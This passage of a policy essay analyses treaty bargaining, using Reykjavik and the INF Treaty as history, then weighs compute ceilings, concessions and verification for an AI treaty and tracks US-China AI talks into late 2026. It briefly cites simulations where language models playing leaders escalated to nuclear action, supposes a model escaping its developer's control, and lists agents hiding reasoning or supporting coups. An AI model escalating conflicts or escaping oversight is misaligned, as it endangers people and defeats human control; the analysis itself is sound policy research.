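The drop from 80% to 44% is large, but it isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a plan like this is fair to the United States, and also thinks that Gorbachev is five times as likely to propose an unfair plan as a fair one. After hearing that he proposed it, that person should put the chance that it is fair at

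(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5) = 44%.

The experiment measured shares of people, not anyone's estimate of a probability, so the match is a coincidence. But it shows that a sensible person could react as strongly as these pedestrians did.

The pedestrians also had less information than negotiators do. They judged a brief description, so the author's name was one of their few clues, while a government can have experts study a text for months. The experiment still matters for treaties because leaders need public support to ratify them.

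Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) tested reactions to real peace plans in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. Israeli Jews liked a plan written by their own government less when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed it came from the other side. Jewish hawks also thought a proposal from Israel's own dovish government was relatively bad for their people, though Jewish doves did not. So a leader's proposal may be devalued at home as well as abroad.

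A third study by Maoz and colleagues looked at whether people interpret the terms differently depending on who they think wrote them. If they do, precise wording might help, since it leaves less room for a suspicious reading.

Reactive devaluation is a particular problem for this bargain. Bland and Ross argue that each side must see that the other's losses are real and heartfelt before it will accept losses of its own. But in logrolling, the receiver may notice how little the concession hurts the giver and conclude that it is worth little. Having a third party propose the trade won't always help, because the weaker side may find it humiliating to accept terms from a powerful outsider.

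### Proposals nobody expected to succeed

American officials reacted to Gorbachev's real proposals much as the pedestrians did. When he proposed in January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000, many treated the offer as pure propaganda, according to the National Security Archive (2016), although Reagan welcomed it.

The officials were partly right to suspect the plan's drafters. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton trace the plan to the Soviet General Staff, led by Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev. Gorbachev's spokesman later said the drafters saw almost no chance that the Americans would accept it but valued it as propaganda. If the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces. But Gorbachev himself was serious about the plan, so the officials misjudged him.

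The United States had made a similar offer in November 1981. Under Reagan's "zero option", both sides would give up intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union had been deploying such missiles, the SS-20s, since 1976, while the American ones would not arrive until late 1983. Moscow would therefore have had to scrap deployed missiles in return for the United States cancelling planned ones, and it refused.

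### The package at Reykjavik

When Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, Gorbachev accepted most of the zero option. He stopped insisting that a deal count British and French nuclear weapons, and agreed to cut or even eliminate Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Asia.

But Gorbachev offered this only as part of a package that also covered long-range weapons and missile defence. The United States would have to keep to the 1972 treaty restricting missile defences and accept limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan to defend the country against ballistic missiles, partly from space. Gorbachev feared the United States could use SDI for a first strike. Reagan refused the limits, the Americans asked for a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles, and the summit ended without a deal.

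Savranskaya and Blanton report that the Soviet Ministry of Defence agreed to give up the missiles only because the package firmly linked them to long-range and space weapons. Splitting the package would therefore also break an internal bargain with the military.

### Untying it

Several people encouraged Moscow to do so anyway. In January 1987, Vice President George Bush sent Reagan's national security adviser a memorandum that he described as a "call for a special channel". In his cover note, which the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Union, October 1986–January 1989* reprints, Bush wrote that Anatoly Dobrynin, the former Soviet ambassador in Washington, had obviously prompted the idea.

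In early February, Henry Kissinger and other former American officials visited Moscow as private citizens. They told Akhromeyev that the package could not succeed and that the two countries should negotiate on each issue separately. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, gave similar advice at a forum in Moscow.

Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, argued for splitting the package in a memorandum on 25 February. He argued mostly from American politics and said little about SDI or Soviet security, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The right was strong in Washington, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, and less than two years of his presidency remained. Yakovlev thought getting any arms agreement in that time would take a major new initiative. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear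 testing, which would look bad in Europe.

The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February. A negotiating history released by the CIA dates the American draft treaty to 4 March.

Dropping the link didn't end the American demands. In Moscow in April, Secretary of State George Shultz insisted that the treaty cover shorter-range missiles too, including a new Soviet one called the Oka. Otherwise, he said, the United States would have to deploy similar missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union had tested the Oka only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's planned minimum of 500, but Gorbachev gave way, which meant destroying 239 Okas.

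Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, kept Akhromeyev out of that part of the meeting. He came in afterwards, so press reports made it look as if he had approved. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". Then a West German amateur pilot flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace Sokolov.

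Gorbachev's concessions had shown the Americans how badly he wanted a treaty. In October he complained to Shultz that they were trying to "squeeze as much as possible out of us".

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. *Milestones*, a State Department history, notes that it eliminated a whole class of nuclear weapons and required intrusive inspections. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States:

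| | Intermediate-range | Shorter-range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |

The limit lasted until the United States withdrew in August 2019.

### Other explanations for the treaty

The timing suggests that untying the package mattered, but several other things had also changed.

One was that the Soviet leadership had come to fear SDI less. Soviet scientists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev doubted that the technology would work, and in March 1986 Gorbachev had already told the Politburo to stop being afraid of it. By 1987 he was therefore giving up less by dropping his demand for a limit on SDI.

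American missiles probably helped as well. In 1981 Reagan could offer only to cancel a future deployment, but from late 1983 he had missiles in Europe to trade away. Gorbachev described the new Pershing IIs, which could reach Soviet targets within minutes, as "a gun pressed to our temple". Reagan's military build-up as a whole is harder to credit, since Dobrynin thought Reagan's belligerence had made Moscow less willing to compromise.

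Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* gives more weight to the peace movement and argues that the administration adapted its policy to the antinuclear mood. That may explain why the United States proposed zero, but not why the Soviet Union accepted it separately in February 1987 after tying it to SDI in October 1986.

Disputes over inspections had also blocked earlier agreements. In March 1987 the Soviet side accepted inspections at any time and place, and was soon willing to go further than the Americans. West Germany removed another obstacle in August, when Chancellor Helmut Kohl said it would scrap its Pershing missiles once the American and Soviet missiles were gone.

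Splitting the package was probably necessary, because Reagan wouldn't give up SDI and nothing suggests that he was about to change his mind. But it clearly wasn't enough. If the Soviet Union had dropped the link to SDI but refused inspections, the treaty would probably have failed, as the full test ban did in 1963.

### When to tie issues and when to split them

Suppose a deal on one issue would give each side 10 points. A deal on a second issue would give the first side 5 points and take 20 from the second side. If the first side ties the two deals together, it would gain 15 points from the package and the second side would lose 10, so the second side refuses. Both then miss the 10 points they could have had from the first deal alone. At Reykjavik, the missiles were the first issue and SDI was the second, though the numbers are invented.

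Other numbers give different answers. Each pair below shows the first side's gain and then the second side's:

| Core alone | Added issue | Together | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 5, −20 | 15, −10 | Split |
| 30, −10 | −5, 20 | 25, 10 | Tie |
| 30, −10 | 5, −5 | 35, −15 | Look for another issue to add |

A government should therefore tie another issue to its core limit only if the limit can't pass alone and the addition compensates the side that objects. The three-mile limit couldn't pass alone in 1930, and adding a zone would have compensated at least some of the objectors. The Soviet package of 1986 met neither condition. An agreement on intermediate-range missiles could pass without limits on SDI, and adding them made the deal worse for the side Gorbachev had to persuade.

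The rule has an exception for hard bargaining. If the other side lost only 8 points on the second issue, the package would be worth 15 points to the first side and 2 to the other, which might reluctantly accept it. Suppose the first side thinks the probability of acceptance is *q*, and that a refusal would end the talks for good. Tying the issues is then worth 15*q* to the first side on average, while splitting them is worth a certain 10, so tying them is better only if *q* is above two-thirds.

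But if the first side can untie the package after a refusal, and the delay costs it only 1 point, tying is worth

15*q* + 9(1 − *q*) = 9 + 6*q*,

which is more than 10 if *q* is above one-sixth. On that view, Gorbachev's package may have been a reasonable opening bid, and his mistake would have been to hold on to it for too long.

This works only if the other side doesn't expect it. A government that expects its rival to split the package will refuse even a package worth 2 points and wait for the separate deal worth 10. Waiting can also be riskier than it looks. Yakovlev worried that Reagan would leave office before the two sides had signed anything.

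Splitting a package can also make the remaining issue harder to settle. Bland and Ross warn that logrolling is no longer possible once only one issue remains and one side's gain on it is the other's loss. The governments that objected to a separate treaty on biological weapons had a similar worry. Before settling the easy issue, a government should check whether it will later need to offer concessions on that issue in exchange for agreement on the hard one.

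Gorbachev's highest priority was a treaty that would halve long-range nuclear weapons, and he wanted to sign it in 1988, while Reagan was still president. He hoped the INF Treaty would make it easier to reach. But he continued to link cuts in long-range weapons to limits on missile defence, and he had already given up the intermediate-range missiles that might have helped him get those limits. The two countries didn't sign a treaty reducing long-range weapons until July 1991, two and a half years after Reagan left office.

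## What could be held and what could be given in a treaty on advanced AI

Gorbachev and Reagan agreed on what they were bargaining over because both sides could count missiles. Governments negotiating a treaty on advanced AI would first have to choose something to count. They would also have to find a concession that didn't help the other side build the systems the treaty was meant to restrict.

### Three candidates for the core limit

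The most detailed proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It limits *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. They would rather limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, whereas a developer can calculate the compute in advance. Training a leading model also takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide.

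Another candidate is a ban on named dangerous uses or capabilities. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal with more than 200 prominent signatories, urged governments to agree on such bans by the end of 2026. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how treaties could bind AI agents, suggests that states could agree not to let these agents hide their reasoning from people, carry out AI research uncontrollably fast, break into certain national networks or support coups.

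Some of these terms prohibit an act, and others prohibit a capability. A ban on using AI to attack another country's power grid is narrow, but states that launch such attacks do so secretly. A ban on systems able to carry out such an attack is much broader, because defenders need systems with the same skills to find weaknesses in their own networks. Finke notes that nobody has defined capability levels that a developer could not deliberately get around. Governments may also disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to give up.

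The narrowest candidate is a rule that only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe simulations by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated conflicts to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action.

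But the rule could leave a lot of room for displacement. Fujimoto and Benz report that the United States plans to connect nuclear command and control to a wider military network, in which AI helps commanders interpret incoming information. A person could still make the final decision while relying almost entirely on information the software had selected.

Governments may not need much persuading to accept this rule, since few leaders want to lose control of their own weapons. If both sides already want it, neither needs to offer a concession for it.

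| Core limit | How narrow? | How strict? | How easily can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training compute | Depends on the number | A fixed maximum | Fairly easily for large clusters of chips |
| Ban on named uses | Narrow if the list is short | Complete for each use on the list | With difficulty, because states act in secret |
| Ban on named capabilities | Often broad, because capabilities have many uses | Depends on the definition | Only by testing a model that already exists |
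| Human control of nuclear weapons | Very narrow | Complete for the decision to launch | Hardly at all |

Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements that inspectors rely on in nuclear arms control. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, so experts developed equipment to distinguish the two missiles by the neutrons each emitted. Their argument is persuasive for capabilities but weaker for compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure their electricity use.

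### Is the MIRI draft narrow?

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause a catastrophe if developers build it with present methods. Their draft treaty would start with the United States and China, and other countries would join later. It sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
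| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve each run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of older models, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Connecting more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared facilities, under monitoring |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

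By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of that. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above this threshold, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Under the draft's limit, a new model could match GPT-4 with about a twentieth of the compute if training methods have improved fast enough. Suppose they become three times as efficient each year. Between GPT-4's training in 2022 and the draft's publication in 2025, they would have improved 27-fold, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the older methods, which is slightly more than GPT-4 used.

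Even so, the limit covers almost everything leading developers do when they train a new model. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and training across scattered sites. Governments could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

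The core limit is strict, but it is narrow in the sense that it would stop few people from working as they do now. This differs from the way a three-mile territorial sea was narrow. Few individuals own 16 H100s, and companies could keep running the models they already have. But the governments that would have to sign it are the ones whose companies would lose the most.

### How the ceiling weakens

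A government could ask for a higher ceiling, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, which would affect only the largest developers. The trouble is that any fixed ceiling weakens as methods improve. If efficiency grows by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years a run at the ceiling *C* can do what would have taken

*C* × *rᵗ*

when the treaty was signed.

Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3 times a year, which comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. The study's 95% confidence interval corresponds to a rate between about 1.8 and 5.3 times a year, so the gain over two years could be between about 3 and 28 times.

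*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many tests of AI models into one scale and used it to estimate efficiency gains. Its estimates were somewhat higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. A rate of 6 fits that description, but it is rough because such estimates depend on which models and tests researchers compare. A rate of 60 comes from informal analysis of recent models. It is much less certain and best treated as a worst case.

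| Efficiency gain per year | Gain after two years | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then match | Time 16 H100s would then need to match a 10²⁴ run at signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 81 days |
| 6 times | 36 times | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 20 days |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 5 hours |

When the treaty was signed, 16 H100s would have needed about two years for that run. The last column matters because the draft lets anyone own that many chips without monitoring. To keep unmonitored clusters as weak as they were at signing, governments would have to cut the threshold by the same factor as efficiency rose. If efficiency tripled each year, the threshold would fall from 16 chips to fewer than two after two years, and to a fifth of a chip after four, which is about as powerful as a good home computer.

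This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research. They also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 7.

Their research limits would presumably slow the drift. A ceiling might slow it too, because researchers often need large experiments to find out whether a new method works. The rates in the table come from years in which developers kept using more compute, so they may be too high for a world with a treaty. But they may be too low if developers who can no longer add chips put more effort into efficiency.

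Raising the ceiling makes the limit narrower but also shortens the time it remains effective. Suppose that models become dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods (nobody knows the true figure). If efficiency triples each year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow a dangerous model after about six years, and a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP after about two.

Governments could also lower the ceiling as methods improve. Under the draft, the head of its technical body could do so at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. This resembles the problem Fearon described, because the country that gains most from the drift could veto the lower ceiling that would stop it.

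### What the other side could get

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI. If one became worried while the other cared more about its economy and about not falling behind, the worried government might offer some of the following concessions.

**Access to existing models.** The draft lets countries keep using current AI services as long as inspectors can confirm that nobody is using the chips to train banned models. This would preserve much of AI's economic value. But a country that already has its own models, or has downloaded openly released ones, gets little that it wouldn't have without the treaty.

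O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" calls for sharing the benefits of advanced AI. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses similar deals, in which leading states commit to share future gains with allies, unaligned states or even rivals, but notes that the promise may be hard to enforce later. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons had the same trouble enforcing Article VI. A country that had given up training its own models would have little power over a leading state that stopped sharing.

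Under the draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. Scher and colleagues present this as a reason to join. They are more cautious about chipmaking machines, which members could buy only if the United States and China both agreed. AI chips typically last a few years, but a factory could keep producing them long after its owner had left the treaty.

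**Freedom for specialised AI.** The draft allows research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and industrial robots, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. The technical body could also permit training above the ceiling for activities it considered safe, including self-driving vehicles. Industries that mainly need such tools would lose less.

**Broad principles.** MIRI suggests that the two countries could begin with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. Fujimoto and Benz cite a proposal by Horowitz and colleagues for confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than agreed limits. A government gives up little by offering such principles, so they are unlikely to persuade anyone to accept a strict ceiling.

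The value of these concessions depends partly on whether the treaty seems fair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A country behind in AI might see a freeze on training in a similar way. The leading country could object too. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under their plan.

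### A date for ending or relaxing the limit

A government may also accept a strict limit more readily if it knows when the limit could end. MIRI's draft treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, and members would review the treaty every three years.

Finke proposes a five-year compute ceiling. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the ceiling, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

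Finke's reason for combining a date with later conditions is that each has weaknesses on its own:

- A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it may arrive before AI is safe. Developers could also spend the last years preparing to expand as soon as it passed.
- Progress in safety is a more accurate guide, but governments may disagree about when there has been enough.
- A period without AI accidents would be easy to check. It wouldn't show that much more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose.

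Finke gives an example of how hard it can be to measure safety. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. The developers then opened the test to the public, and several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limit after the first result would have done so too early.

The expiry date is a good concession to offer a government that expects its view of AI to change. A side that mainly wants time to solve a technical problem gives up less by offering it. But after five years, the party that wants the limit to end has the stronger position, because the limit can't be extended without its agreement.

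The drift of the ceiling also interferes with Finke's plan. He expects the parties to raise the ceiling in stages once they meet agreed conditions, and he acknowledges that AI would continue to improve under a fixed one. If efficiency tripled each year, a run at the ceiling could do 243 times as much after five years. The limit would in effect have loosened substantially before anyone decided that it was safe to loosen it.

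Finke recommends allowing a country to leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the treaty suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. Four months is about the fastest that anyone has built a leading data centre. The short notice period would protect members against outsiders, but a member planning to break away would also have to wait only four months.

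### Chips and research can also weaken the limit

Several of these concessions could help a country do what the ceiling forbids. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states have still managed to control some of it. They argue that the prospects for control depend on how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy.

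If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating. If the technology is deeply embedded, that access is more likely to expose military or commercial secrets. A technology with both problems is the hardest case, because governments are then least willing to accept the inspections a treaty needs.

AI seems close to that case. A data centre can run a medical chatbot one week and train a banned model the next, and inspectors who looked closely enough to notice might also see a company's trade secrets or an army's plans. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rates AI as less favourable for an agreement than nuclear, chemical or biological technology on every dimension it compares. It describes AI's civilian and military uses as inseparable, and says verifying a limit on military AI would be impossible.

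Chip supply shows the danger most clearly. This table uses the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume for 16 H100s and applies it to larger clusters:

| H100-equivalents | Could other governments find them? | Time for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
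| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |

A country that legally obtained 100,000 chips for permitted uses could break a ceiling of 10²⁶ in less than two weeks. With 10,000 chips, it would need about as long as Finke's notice period. Large shipments of chips might therefore get the other side to accept the limit but make the limit much easier to abandon.

The table also shows that a low ceiling is harder to verify than a high one. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could break a ceiling of 10²⁴ in 12 days, and governments might not find it in time. The same cluster would need three years to break a ceiling of 10²⁶. A lower ceiling stays effective for longer as methods improve, but inspectors have to find much smaller clusters to enforce it.

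Freedom to do specialised research raises a similar problem, because a team trying to train a medical model more cheaply might discover a method that also works for general models. The draft would let its technical body decide which projects to restrict, but officials would often have to judge research before anyone knew what it would produce.

Access to existing models may also be a bigger concession now than when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. They thought it wasn't obvious that the models of August 2025 could speed up work on superintelligence much. Models have become considerably better at AI research since then. If a country could run thousands of copies to look for better training methods, shifting effort into the permitted activity would directly weaken the ceiling.

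### What monitoring could do about it

Supporters of verification reply that a treaty can let a country have chips without letting it use them however it likes. A country could receive chips on condition that inspectors can see how it uses them, much as Egypt regained the Sinai with limits on its army there.

Scher and colleagues think training is easier to recognise than *The Tragedy of Productivity* suggests. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model exchange far more data with one another than chips that run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between chips, which would still let a chatbot run but make large-scale training impractical. They could also use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

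*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how the United States and China could check each other in this way. The aim is to make it hard to lie without getting caught, which several imperfect methods may achieve together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly proposes six layers of verification for large-scale AI, drawing on experience with nuclear and other weapons.

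That experience is mixed. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request inspections at short notice, but none has ever done so, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. AI monitoring also needs more technical work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure enough for governments to monitor remotely would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would probably have to be on site.

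Military data centres are the weak point in verification. The draft allows gentler inspections at sensitive facilities, partly because governments would otherwise refuse to sign, but a government that wanted to cheat could do its banned training there. Verification could therefore deal reasonably well with companies that train too large a model, but less well with armies that do.

If monitoring works, chip supply has an advantage over most other concessions, because the supplier can stop deliveries after a violation. Existing chips would still run for a few years, so the penalty would take effect slowly. It would also be weaker if the buyer learned to make its own chips. China already produces some AI chips, although most advanced ones come from a few companies elsewhere.

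### Which trades look most promising?

A compute ceiling in exchange for supervised chips is probably the best of these trades for a country with few chips and little prospect of leading in AI. It would give up computing it could hardly have done anyway and get chips it needs. The case for this trade is weaker between the United States and China, because both want to lead and the chips are worth most to the side that might use them to break the ceiling. An expiry clause may matter more there, provided the ceiling doesn't drift too far before then.

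These ratings are judgements based on the proposals above and on how similar trades worked in earlier treaties:

| Core limit and concession | Do the sides' priorities differ? | Will the concession stay bounded? | Where could activity move? | Can others check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ceiling for access to existing models | Yes, if one side mainly wants AI for its economy | Less so as users get more out of each model | Using existing models to do AI research | Fairly well for training, poorly for how people use models |
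| Compute ceiling for chip supply | Yes for countries short of chips, less so for rivals | Only with monitoring and strict controls on chip-making equipment | Hidden clusters and military sites | Well for large clusters, poorly for small ones |
| Compute ceiling for specialised AI | Yes, if industry mainly needs specialised tools | Only with a short list of exceptions | General research under a specialised label | With difficulty, because inspectors must judge research |
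| Compute ceiling for an expiry clause | Yes, if one side mainly wants time and the other fears a permanent limit | Yes on paper, but better methods relax the ceiling early | Preparations to expand after the expiry date | Easily for the date, less so for safety conditions |
| Ban on named uses for shared benefits | Yes, if the leader fears misuse and others want growth | Yes for money, less so for technology | Dangerous uses not on the list | Easily for payments, poorly for secret uses |
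| Human control of nuclear weapons for broad principles | Hardly, since both sides want control | Yes, because the principles require little | AI advice that shapes the human decision | Hardly at all |

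## How negotiations on AI have used such packages up to late 2026

The American and Chinese governments have endorsed one narrow limit on AI, that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They haven't agreed to restrict how powerful their AI systems become, and neither has publicly offered the other anything in return for such a restriction.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and the meeting went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the discussion drifted into complaints about politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

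In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement did not provide for inspections, and neither side seems to have traded anything for it. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, so the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it.

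That is mostly convincing, though the Americans did value the statement. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing wants to build on the 2024 statement, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He would bring in the other nuclear powers and agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command systems, since he thinks a total ban is unrealistic. The statement's wording lets software select the information on which a person bases a decision, and red lines could address that gap. They would also require the armed forces to give something up, so governments might start asking for something in return.

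### The dialogue agreed in May 2026

The two governments didn't formally discuss AI risks again until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), includes 200 Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year in farm sales and Chinese action on rare-earth shortages, but nothing on AI. Neither government has said that AI was part of a package with these items.

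Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would produce a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". This had become more urgent after 7 April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown weaknesses in widely used software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could protect their systems, but included no Chinese institutions and refused a request from a Chinese think tank.

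Lizzi Lee writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing feared American firms would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese networks stayed exposed. China might therefore value access for defensive purposes as a concession. The right would be limited to defense, but that limit would be hard to maintain because attackers could use the same model. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave such access off the agenda because it is "politically radioactive" in Washington.

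They also reject the idea of a trade, such as an American offer of more powerful chips in return for Chinese limits on openly released models. They want each side to share its methods for assessing and reducing risks, and then act for its own reasons. They argue that trust is low and that China would regard pressure over open models as an attempt to hold back its industry.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, proposes agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. But he would keep export controls out of the talks, so it isn't clear why China would accept.

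The disagreement depends on the goal of the talks. Governments can exchange testing methods or keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons without further concessions, and adding chips to those talks would only make agreement harder. A ceiling on training compute, however, would require both countries to give up a lot, so parallel action can't produce one unless both governments come to want it anyway.

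Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes something closer to a limit with a carve-out. AI Safety in China reports that she wants talks to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and AI in nuclear command, and not to become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open models or scientific exchange. An American government that cared mostly about those dangers could offer to hold back on such restrictions. Cai was writing as a scholar, though, and the Chinese government hasn't proposed this trade.

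### Washington, September 2026

When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments published similar accounts of what they had agreed on AI. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same two items, and both accounts put the next round in November. The Americans said the countries had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement still called it AI.

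The commitment to a channel is weak as well as broad. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other. If an American model escaped its developer's control and the US government didn't report it, China couldn't point to a rule that the US had broken.

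A channel could still prevent a crisis in which one country mistakes the other's malfunctioning AI for an attack. Both countries want to avoid such a crisis, so neither needed a concession to agree to the channel.

American officials were explicit about how far they would go. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump had told American companies not to slow down, and before the summit he said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, he added that China held the same position.

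There is less evidence about China's position. Xi spoke that week about developing AI for good and keeping it under human control, which is compatible with moving fast. Lee expected Beijing to write rules and speed up deployment at the same time. China has not announced a plan to slow down, but Trump's account of its position does not amount to a refusal by China.

Earlier that month, Bessent had said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). If he meant this literally, the United States cares about little besides staying ahead, and no concession on another issue could make up for losing the lead. If China felt the same way, the two governments would have little to trade because their priorities would match, though they could still cooperate against accidents and terrorism, which would hurt both.

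### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

At a dinner in New York on 10 November, Bessent described what Washington expected from the next round of talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Treasury's published text, quoted in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), also covers tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

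Each side probably gives up little by exchanging test methods. But governments may hold back the most useful tests, because a detailed test for a dangerous skill can help a developer train a model in that skill.

The September promises were also still incomplete. In mid-November the incident channel was not yet working, and senior officials mostly contacted each other directly, according to Reuters' sources in VOA (2026). VOA also reports that the United States and nine partners had just agreed to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

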